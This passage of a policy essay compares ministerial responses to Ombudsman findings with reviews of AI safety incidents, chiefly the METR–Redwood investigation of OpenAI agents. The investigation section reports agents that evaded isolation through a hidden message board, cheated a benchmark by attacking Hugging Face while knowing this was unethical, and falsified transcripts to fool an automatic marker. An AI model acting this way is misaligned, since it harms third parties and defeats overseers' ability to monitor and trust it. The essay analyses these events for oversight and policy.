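| The Secretary of State | Whenever the minister honestly and rationally takes a different view |
| The Court of Appeal, 2008 | When the minister has cogent reasons for rejecting it, beyond preferring another view |

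Under the Court of Appeal's test, a minister who rejects a finding by the Ombudsman needs a reason for setting aside that particular finding, and the decision to reject it must be rational in light of the purpose of the 1967 Act that created the office. Parliament gave the Ombudsman the job of deciding whether there was maladministration, so the minister cannot decide the question afresh, and it is not enough that a reasonable person could share the minister's opinion. The minister does not have to prove that the Ombudsman acted irrationally, though that would be a powerful reason for rejecting the finding.

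The court concluded that the rejection of the leaflet finding failed this test and was irrational. The government had argued that the minister could rationally believe that nobody reading PEC 3 would take it for a guarantee. Chadwick thought this was the wrong question, because the Ombudsman had explained why the leaflet was incomplete and potentially misleading, and the minister needed an answer to that explanation. *Victory again in Judicial Review Appeal*, a campaigner's account by Altmann, quotes the judgment as finding that "nothing" in part of the department's case responded to "the specific criticisms".

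A minister who simply disagreed, saying "I have read the leaflet and I do not think it misleads", would fail, but one who showed that the Ombudsman had overlooked a warning printed on the next page might well succeed. The harder cases are those in which a minister answers the criticism, but not very well. The word "cogent" suggests that the court will look at the quality of the reasons rather than simply ask whether it agrees with them.

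The government thought the test too demanding. According to the Pensions Action Group, it sought permission to appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest court, arguing that a sincere and rational difference of view should be enough to reject the Ombudsman's findings. The group called this staggering. The government's position had some justification, since ministers answer to Parliament for public money and the Ombudsman does not, but it would have left the findings with almost no legal weight.

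The Court of Appeal left a good deal to politics. According to case notes published by Oxford University Press, it thought a minister who refuses a recommended remedy must justify this "in the parliamentary arena". The judges also thought it would be strange if a minister could not tell MPs, when explaining such a refusal, that the underlying finding was wrong.

A 2009 case about Equitable Life, Britain's oldest mutual life insurer, showed that a successful challenge may achieve little. The Ombudsman had reported on how regulators behaved before the company nearly collapsed, and a group representing about 21,000 policyholders challenged the government's response. Out-Law News' *Equitable Life policyholders claim court victory* reports that the High Court found the government had no cogent reasons for dismissing findings of maladministration and injustice. But the court did not find sufficient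 grounds to overturn the government's chosen compensation scheme.

Neither Devlin nor Radcliffe reported under an Act like the Ombudsman's, so applying the test to their reports is only a thought experiment. Manningham-Buller's case against Banda might have passed, because he pointed to particular facts and explained why they outweighed the commission's view. The 1967 White Paper on the D-notices would have been less likely to pass, because it cited what officials had always believed, which did not really answer the committee's finding about what had happened in practice.

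### The state pension age

In another pensions dispute, the government accepted that it was at fault but still refused to pay. In March 2024 the Ombudsman published a final report on how the Department for Work and Pensions had told women born in the 1950s about the increase in their state pension age, which Parliament had decided on in 1995. The Ombudsman found maladministration because the department had been too slow to write to the women individually, and recommended compensation of between £1,000 and £2,950 for each of those affected.

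In December 2024 the government accepted the finding of maladministration and apologised for the delay, but it refused to set up a compensation scheme. It argued that most of the women already knew the age was rising, that earlier letters would have made little difference, and that a scheme would be very expensive. Ministers later reconsidered and refused compensation again on 29 January 2026.

This was the reverse of what Wilson did in 1967, when he rejected findings but carried out the reforms. It also looks legally safer, because ministers need cogent reasons to reject findings but have much more freedom over remedies. The government's objection to the cost of compensation concerned only the remedy. But it also said that earlier letters would have made little difference, which disputed the Ombudsman's view that the delay had caused injustice. After the Equitable Life case, a minister presumably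 needs cogent reasons for that claim, even after apologising fully for the maladministration.

The dispute continued into the autumn of 2026, when Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked what the Ombudsman's findings meant for the department's policies on financial redress. UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) gives the two-sentence reply of 19 October from Torsten Bell, a minister in the department, who referred Savage to the position of 29 January and to the published decision. Ministers have to answer to Parliament for refusing a remedy, but once they have given their reasons, they can keep referring MPs to those reasons.

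## The independent review of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Ministers appointed Devlin and Radcliffe, and Parliament created the Ombudsman. The closest equivalent for an AI safety incident was a review by three researchers who answered to no government. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, let them spend six days in its offices.

### What happened in July 2026

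OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks each require a model to exploit a particular flaw in a program. The company ran the models as tens of thousands of agents, each able to take actions on a computer and work by itself for hours or days. OpenAI said it had meant to keep the agents off the internet, and had turned off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

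*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages that others could read. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they accessed private records and shared them on the board. Some agents also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

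The attack grew quickly on 11 July. Early the next morning, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those directing the others. The investigators could not establish why, but thought an outside process had probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI's agents had already been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage in an internal company system. OpenAI paused some of its tests, replaced the system, which erased its messages, and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents were communicating again within a day. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, counted several missed chances to spot the activity, the first in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board.

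### How the investigators worked

On 29 July METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment, which was METR's usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis, which they estimated was worth about $400,000. They could use this access only for the investigation, so it was not a fee, but it meant that OpenAI supplied the main tool as well as the evidence for an investigation into its own agents.

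The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to their behaviour. The first six closely resembled questions the investigators had already published in a description of how outsiders might examine such an incident. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The company had an obvious interest in that question, because a flawed benchmark is a smaller problem than a misbehaving model, but the question was still sensible.

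The investigators did not examine three subjects from their earlier list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans for preventing another incident. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

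The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the investigators back on 5 August, after their first report raised questions about the data, and again on 15 August, after their second report pointed out gaps. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent had reasoned and done. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

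The additional transcripts corrected at least one serious misunderstanding. The investigators had repeatedly seen the word "PHASEONE" and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually that of an agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. They published ten days after that visit ended. If OpenAI had not invited them back, their account would presumably have overlooked one of the main participants.

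They tested how complete the new set was by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they thought the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

The investigators also could not use the unreleased research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation. They had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They spoke in some depth to nine of the company's researchers, whom they found forthcoming. OpenAI attested that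 the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

Most of the transcripts were also very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The other 5 per cent or so of the attackers had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors they did not catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

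The investigators had a model summarise the evidence, though the Radcliffe committee would hardly have let a colleague of the main witnesses do so. They said they could not otherwise have done the work in the time, which the figures support, and they checked what they could by hand. Counts of messages are fairly reliable, but the model may have influenced accounts of what an agent was trying to do.

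### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers where it had redacted something. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they had noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing "important to our conclusions".

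The cuts the investigators noted were mainly to protect intellectual property. OpenAI removed some figures and some of the background on how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, and they paraphrased others.

The company also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said this had affected "judgment calls" in the drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims. The admission was candid, but a reader cannot tell where they chose a milder word or decided not to argue over a cut.

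### What they found

The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was marking the test. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The designers of the benchmark, ExploitGym, had not intended this, and estimate that it affects roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. The agents found a shortcut to the right answers within hours, but concluded from a published paper about the benchmark that a marker would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have handed in the answers and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

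This largely answered OpenAI's question. The impossible tasks pushed agents to look widely for ways to cheat, and the number running at once gave them many others to cooperate with. But the benchmark does not explain everything, because the agents had instructions to use only the intended method. Their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent took part.

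Besides swapping tips, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that others could use the results. An agent called PHASEONE sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE. They believed that the group had achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, but warned that their analysis model might have exaggerated how impressive and well organised the group's work was.

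One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the agents' behavior. This was probably the investigators' most useful lead on the cause, but they could not pursue it because it was outside their scope.

At least 20 per cent of the agents in the set showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents meant to deceive the automatic marker, not a human reader. Of the main findings, the one on concealment is the least secure, because the evidence comes from the same records the agents were trying to falsify. The investigators looked for subtler cases and found none, but said they could not rule them out.

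All these findings were about the agents. Radcliffe's committee, by contrast, had to decide whether a newspaper had broken a D-notice and whether its editor had defied the rules. Wijk and colleagues did not say whether anyone at OpenAI had broken a rule or should have stopped the tests after the outage of 4 July. A government that rejected their findings would be disputing an account of what software did, not necessarily defending anyone from blame.

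### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It had drawn partly on the investigators' work, but they had not seen its report in advance and had not agreed to check it. The two documents overlapped only in part:

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents in May | Outside their scope | Covered |
| The outage of early July | Short account | Covered |
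| The attack on Hugging Face | Covered in detail | Covered |
| Activity against OpenAI's own systems | Outside their scope | Covered |
| The agents' reasoning, word for word | Up to thirty passages | Almost none |
| OpenAI's response and plans | Outside their scope | Covered |

OpenAI therefore told the public several important things that no outsider had verified. It said that its agents had broken into its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's, and that this continued after 13 July, the last day the investigators could consider. It also said that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This may be true, but it is a reassuring claim by the company about itself, and the investigators had agreed not to examine safeguards.

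The company described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. It promised to tighten security around its research systems, monitor agents' written reasoning, change its training, and make its incident response more centralised.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, found the plans sensible but OpenAI's report thin. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he noted that the report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and included none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. The next day, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he was far more impressed by METR and Redwood's account, and complained that OpenAI had reflected too little on its decisions and its safety culture.

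As the second complaint suggests, neither report gave the public an independent view of why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The outside reviewers had agreed not to examine the company's investigation or safeguards, and OpenAI, by Mowshowitz's account, said little about how its staff made their decisions.

### Whether a developer should choose its own investigators

The subheading of Jackson and Ford's article described the limits of the investigation as "terrifying". There is good reason to worry about them, because OpenAI decided whom to admit and for how long, set the dates, chose the first transcripts and could remove anything that was not public. A company with something to hide could use the same powers to get a favourable report from honest investigators.

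Wilson's government had some of these powers over the Radcliffe inquiry, but Heath had nominated one of the inquiry's members and checked the cuts to the evidence. Nobody had Heath's role in the 2026 review. The public had to take the word of the investigators, who had negotiated the cuts with OpenAI, that the unexplained ones were unimportant.

OpenAI did more than the terms required. When the investigators said the data had gaps, it let them return twice and gave them more than four times as many transcripts. It also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, and its staff answered questions during a busy time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) linked to the investigators' report beside the company's own. No law appears to have required the company to admit anyone, and the investigators described an agreement rather than a legal duty. They called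 the exercise "an excellent precedent".

I would not dismiss this reply, since the alternative in July 2026 was probably no outside review at all.

The review depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another developer could let in the same reviewers, refuse them a second visit, and still say it had allowed an independent review.

### Later agreements with outside assessors

Two developers have since given outsiders a more permanent role. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

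In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Assessors who are already inside a company when an incident happens probably won't have to spend their first visits finding out which data they lack. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow also sounds stricter than the right OpenAI had in August to remove anything non-public, though much depends on who decides what counts as narrow. Comparing the assessors to bank examiners makes both arrangements seem more independent than they are, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate their scope, whereas these companies invited their assessors.

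### The Australian government's review of itself

The period OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation missed an incident in Australia by about a week. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

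OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, between the Hugging Face investigators' second and third visits. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

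The Australian government announced a rapid review on 24 September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) would lead it, working with several other government bodies, including Services Australia, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. It would assess whether the country's laws, and its arrangements for managing incidents and sharing information, were adequate for cyber incidents involving AI. The review was not independent, because officials were examining the government's own preparations with help from Services Australia, which had overlooked the email. It had more in common with the three civil servants who considered Lohan's complaint in 1967 than with Radcliffe's committee.

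PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticised both OpenAI and the government. It found OpenAI's later cooperation constructive but "the initial timeliness and method of disclosure" inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but not for a new kind of incident like this one. Officials had been unsure how novel the incident was, so they had not considered its wider implications early enough.

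On 10 November ministers published the review's 18 recommendations and said that they had accepted all of them and begun to carry them out. They withheld the report itself at first, which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested was for reasons of national security. This let ministers choose which parts of the report the public heard about. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying the report made clear that "we have really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". PM&C later published the report, and its executive summary is less reassuring than Marles's description.

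Accepting all 18 recommendations was also easier because the government could accept at least two of them and still decide to do nothing. One was that it "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and another was that it "explore" options for timely reporting. Ministers went further and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. They expected to introduce legislation in 2027.

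A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had already advised Albanese in October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, where they would report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. The committee's proposal is closer to the METR–Redwood review than the government's plan is. The government would give the safety assessments to the AI Safety Institute, which would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because it is part of the industry department.

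The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes *Information Age*, asked where the government would find enough capable people to test models and investigate serious incidents. The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to that concern, because three specialists with generous access needed three visits to understand one incident and still relied on an AI model for most of the reading.

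### Whether any government has rejected the findings

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally rejected the METR–Redwood review. No government had appointed the investigators or promised to rely on their judgment, so none had to reply.

A government that wanted to reject the review could cite the limitations the investigators themselves listed, such as the restricted dates, the missing parts of transcripts and the unreliable analysis model. But these are general reasons for caution, and most of them would not show that a particular finding was wrong. To show that, the government would probably need the transcripts, which it would have to get from OpenAI.

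## What would follow if the British government rejected an AI review

No British minister has yet publicly rejected an independent review of an AI safety incident, so the case here is hypothetical. In 2027 a frontier AI developer is testing a new model when some of its agents leave the test environment and get into a British hospital's patient records. The minister for artificial intelligence tells the Commons that the developer broke a promise to report serious incidents promptly to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. The developer answers that it rang AISI the same evening, and that an official there said the promise did not cover internal tests.

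The opposition demands an inquiry. The minister appoints one and tells MPs that the government will rely on its judgment. The inquiry reports some months later, and the minister rejects its main finding. In one version, the inquiry clears the developer, as Radcliffe's committee cleared the *Express*. In the other, it finds that AISI knew about the escape and failed to warn the hospital, although the minister had told MPs that AISI acted properly.

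### What the developer had promised

The accusation would rest on a voluntary promise, because Britain has no law written for frontier AI safety. Leading companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025) said the government expected all of them "to stand by their agreements". The newest pledge dates from early December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, a list of ten for "responsible development" that a British nonprofit had drafted.

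Like D-notices, promises of this kind are broad and have no legal force, and nobody can give a binding ruling on what they mean. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts still disagree about what risks AI poses and how likely they are. A company and a minister could therefore disagree in good faith about whether an escape during a test was a serious incident.

A developer in doubt would probably ask AISI, which Clark told Parliament has "ongoing discussions" with the major developers about their safety frameworks. An AISI official could then end up in Colonel Lohan's position, giving informal answers that ministers learn about only after making an accusation.

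### AISI's access to models

The government set up AISI in 2023. The institute is part of the government and has no regulatory powers. In a written answer of April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that it had tested more than 30 models and that its role was to build evidence to inform the government's decisions. In October 2025 a peer asked whether ministers planned to give it binding functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied by describing its research. The Society for Computers and Law records, in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, that the government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

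AISI can test unreleased models only if developers let it. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed AISI. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched further models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American officials had tested them.

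The American government reversed its request within three weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

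Access does not give AISI control over a release either. In a Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

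### How Britain reacted to the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face prompted questions in Parliament but no British inquiry. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what rules required companies to report such incidents, whether those rules were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

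Three days later, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported some of them, and AISI had reported one of its own. A minister who had to defend AISI over an incident would therefore have some precedent.

In September Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He told another committee chair in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But legislation does not seem close. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker an international agreement on AI, and Narayan wants Britain to help shape the resulting principles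 (Stan, 2026). If the hypothetical incident happened that year, ministers would probably still be relying on voluntary promises.

### Choosing the kind of inquiry

The minister could appoint privy counsellors, set up some other non-statutory review, or create an inquiry with legal powers under the Inquiries Act 2005.

| | Privy counsellors | Other non-statutory review | Inquiry under the 2005 Act |
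|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | Government sets them | Government sets them | Minister sets them and can amend them in the public interest |
| Power to compel evidence | None | None | Chairman can require people to attend and produce evidence |
| Publication | Government decides | Government decides | Minister must normally publish, but can withhold material in the public interest |
| Ruling on legal liability | No power | No power | The Act forbids it |

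Privy counsellors suited the 1967 affair because most of the evidence was in Whitehall and Fleet Street, and officials could show them the secret material. In the AI case, the most important evidence would be the developer's records. Membership of the Privy Council would not entitle them to see those records, and three senior politicians would need even more technical help to understand them than the METR–Redwood investigators did.

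An inquiry under the Act could appoint expert assessors, and section 21 would let its chairman order a witness to attend at a stated time and place. Ignoring such an order without a reasonable excuse is an offence, and the High Court can enforce the order. These powers would work well on AISI officials, the hospital and the developer's British staff, but less well on engineers and computers in California, where a British court would have little practical power. The inquiry might depend on the company's cooperation for the records it most needed.

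Ministers would probably start with a non-statutory review, because it is quicker and leaves them more control. The Act lets a minister convert such a review into a statutory inquiry, as the government did with the inquiry into the Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system. That possibility might persuade a developer to hand over documents it could otherwise withhold.

The choice of panel members would also cause an argument. The House of Commons Library's *Statutory public inquiries* (2022) lists the chair's identity and the terms of reference among the usual subjects of dispute at the start of an inquiry. The Act requires panel members to be impartial, but some of the people who know frontier AI best work or have worked for developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chair of ARIA, the government's advanced research agency, when he took a job at Anthropic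 in September 2026. Officials had agreed that he could do both if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). He resigned from ARIA four days after the job became public. If an inquiry panel had a member in that position, a minister would have an easy reason to reject its report.

The rule on liability would not stop the panel from saying whether the developer had broken its voluntary promise. Under section 2 of the Act, a panel may not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but breaking such a promise is not in itself a crime or a civil wrong. Nor should a panel hold back because readers might infer liability from the facts it finds. The panel could not, however, say whether anyone had committed an offence when the agents entered the hospital's computers.

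### If the report clears the developer

The panel in this version finds that the developer did ring AISI, and that AISI staff and several companies had understood the promise to exclude internal tests. The panel concludes that it would be unfair to say the developer had broken its promise, although the wording alone may have supported the minister.

The minister could say nothing. The Inquiries Act does not oblige a minister to accept a report or even respond to it. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called for new legislation. The government had two months to respond but had not done so three days after the deadline. The minister could also publish the report without disputing it, as Shinwell recommended in 1967.

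A minister who wanted to reject the finding would need to explain why. It would be weak to say that the government had always understood the promise to cover tests, because this would not answer the evidence about what AISI had told companies. A stronger reason would be that the panel had overlooked something, such as an email in which AISI told the developer that tests were included. Lord Gardiner's argument for vetting the secretary would also apply, because AISI may know secret facts about an attack that its staff cannot give a company over the telephone, and a company might reasonably have to accept a warning without seeing the reasons for it. That would justify clearer rules for future calls, but it would not make the developer's account of this call false.

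Rejection would have few direct effects on the developer, which would pay no fine. Its lawyers could quote the report whenever anyone repeated the accusation. The developer could not sue the minister for defamation over words spoken in the Commons, because members have legal protection for what they say there.

The developer could, however, stop sharing its models with AISI, and the government badly wants that access but cannot demand it. The *Express*, by contrast, could only criticise Wilson in print, and other newspapers that disliked his conduct still had reasons to stay in the D-notice system. The developer might not withhold its models, because it would also want British customers and a good reputation for safety. But other developers would learn that an informal answer from AISI gave them no protection, and they might start putting every question through their lawyers. AISI would then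 hear about problems later and in less detail, which would do more harm than an open quarrel with one company.

### If the report faults AISI

In this version, the minister would have a conflict of interest. AISI is part of the government, so the minister would be rejecting criticism of people he or she answers for in Parliament. The government would also normally ask AISI to advise on the report's technical parts. If AISI advised that the panel had misunderstood the agents' behaviour, it might be right, but readers would have good reason to discount its opinion. Heath made a similar complaint about Wilson's advisers in 1967.

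AISI would also have had a fair chance to defend itself. Under the procedural rules for statutory inquiries, a chairman must warn people before criticising them significantly in a report and give them a reasonable opportunity to respond. If AISI had already responded, the minister would need a new argument for rejecting the report.

The developer would have no reason to complain about this rejection and might welcome it, since attention would have moved to AISI. Pressure would come from the hospital, its patients and MPs. Other governments and companies would also have to decide whether to trust AISI with sensitive models after the minister refused to admit a failure that an independent panel had found. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Its position would become harder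 after a public defence that few people believed.

The report might instead fault a developer that the minister had defended. Ministers could have honest grounds for disagreeing, but they would find it hard to prove that they were not protecting AISI's access to the company's next model. They would not face that suspicion if the minister had accused the developer.

### Votes and select committees

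The minister could make a statement and answer questions for an hour without the Commons having to vote. If the opposition used one of its allotted debating days to propose that the House "accepts" the report, the government could offer an amendment that "notes" it and welcomes whatever reforms it recommended, much as Wilson's motion did in 1967. A government with a secure majority would probably win. Its MPs could support the reforms without saying whether the minister had been right about the telephone call.

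Select committees could cause the minister more trouble. In 1967 Radcliffe had to wait for a Lords debate to answer the White Paper. Today a committee could invite the chair of the inquiry to respond within days, then question the minister about the answers. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing of this kind on AI safety on 13 October 2026. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists as witnesses four researchers, then representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally the director of AISI with two senior civil servants. According to the committee's account (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described leaving over safety concerns, and members put this evidence to the companies.

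A hearing like that would suit the hypothetical dispute, because the AISI official and the developer's employee could give their accounts of the same call on the same afternoon. Committees can also ask for documents, though they have few practical ways to punish a foreign company that refuses. A committee would not necessarily protect the minister. Seven of the business committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, but in November it still published a long list of faults in the government's approach. A committee cannot make a minister accept a finding, however. It can only keep asking, and the minister can keep repeating the same answer, as the pensions minister did in October.

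### Whether a court would intervene

The developer, or a patient whose records the agents had read, might ask the High Court to review the minister's rejection of the report. Their best argument would be that the *Bradley* test, which requires cogent reasons for rejecting the Parliamentary Ombudsman's findings, should apply here too.

There is a case for extending that test to statutory inquiries. Parliament gave them an impartial panel and the power to compel evidence under the Inquiries Act. According to the Act's official notes, their purpose is to help restore public confidence by investigating the facts and making recommendations. Allowing a minister to dismiss an inquiry's findings of fact without a proper reason would defeat much of that purpose.

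The arguments against seem stronger. The *Bradley* test depends on the job that Parliament gave the Ombudsman, and the Inquiries Act gives no permanent body a comparable job. A minister decides whether to hold an inquiry and what it should examine, and can end it. According to the official notes, inquiries are also not courts, and their findings "cannot and do not have legal effect". This is not decisive, because ministers do not have to obey the Ombudsman's recommendations either. But it makes it harder to argue that Parliament meant a panel's findings to restrict what a minister may say afterwards.

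A court would therefore probably not apply the full *Bradley* test to an inquiry under the 2005 Act. It would be even less likely to apply it to a review by privy counsellors or any other non-statutory review, because no Act would give the findings any status. The court might ask only whether the minister's position was irrational, a much easier test for a government to pass. It might also say that a public statement of disagreement was a matter for Parliament rather than a decision judges could review.

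The minister's promise to rely on the panel's judgment might help the developer a little. English courts sometimes hold public bodies to a clear and unqualified promise. But "we will rely on their judgment" does not plainly mean "we will never disagree with them", and judges would be reluctant to enforce it that way.

The developer would have a stronger case against the minister if the rejection led to action, such as barring the company from government contracts on the grounds that it had broken its promise. The court could then review a decision with real consequences and ask why the minister had disregarded the panel's contrary finding. Patients might not find a challenge to the minister worth the cost. If they sued the developer or the government for damages, the court would decide on the evidence before it, and neither the panel's finding nor the minister's rejection would settle the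 case.

### What the missing powers would change

The business committee's report of 18 November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. It notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Several of the gaps would directly affect the hypothetical dispute.

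Britain has no statutory power to obtain access to a model. If the minister rejected a report that cleared the developer, AISI could not insist on examining the model to find out who was right. The minister might also decide not to make a justified accusation, knowing that the developer might respond by withdrawing AISI's access. With a legal right of access, the government could criticise a company and keep testing its models.

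No independent body has to verify developers' safety claims, so the inquiry might have to rely on records the company had selected, as the METR–Redwood investigators did at first. The panel might be unable to check those records, which would give the minister the best available reason for rejecting a report that cleared the developer. Independent verification would make such a report more reliable and its rejection harder to defend. It would also give the minister a source of technical advice other than AISI when AISI was the body under criticism.

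The parties would be arguing about a telephone call only because no law requires developers to report incidents. In its September invitation to the four developers (2026), the committee asked whether they would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including cases in which a system got round its safeguards. If the law had set a deadline and defined an incident, the developer would either have filed a report or not, and an AISI official could not have waived the duty in conversation. The same law would also limit the inquiry. Failing to report would probably carry a legal penalty, so the panel could establish when the developer told AISI but could not rule that it was liable. Only a regulator or a court could do that, and a minister could not overturn their decision with a White Paper.

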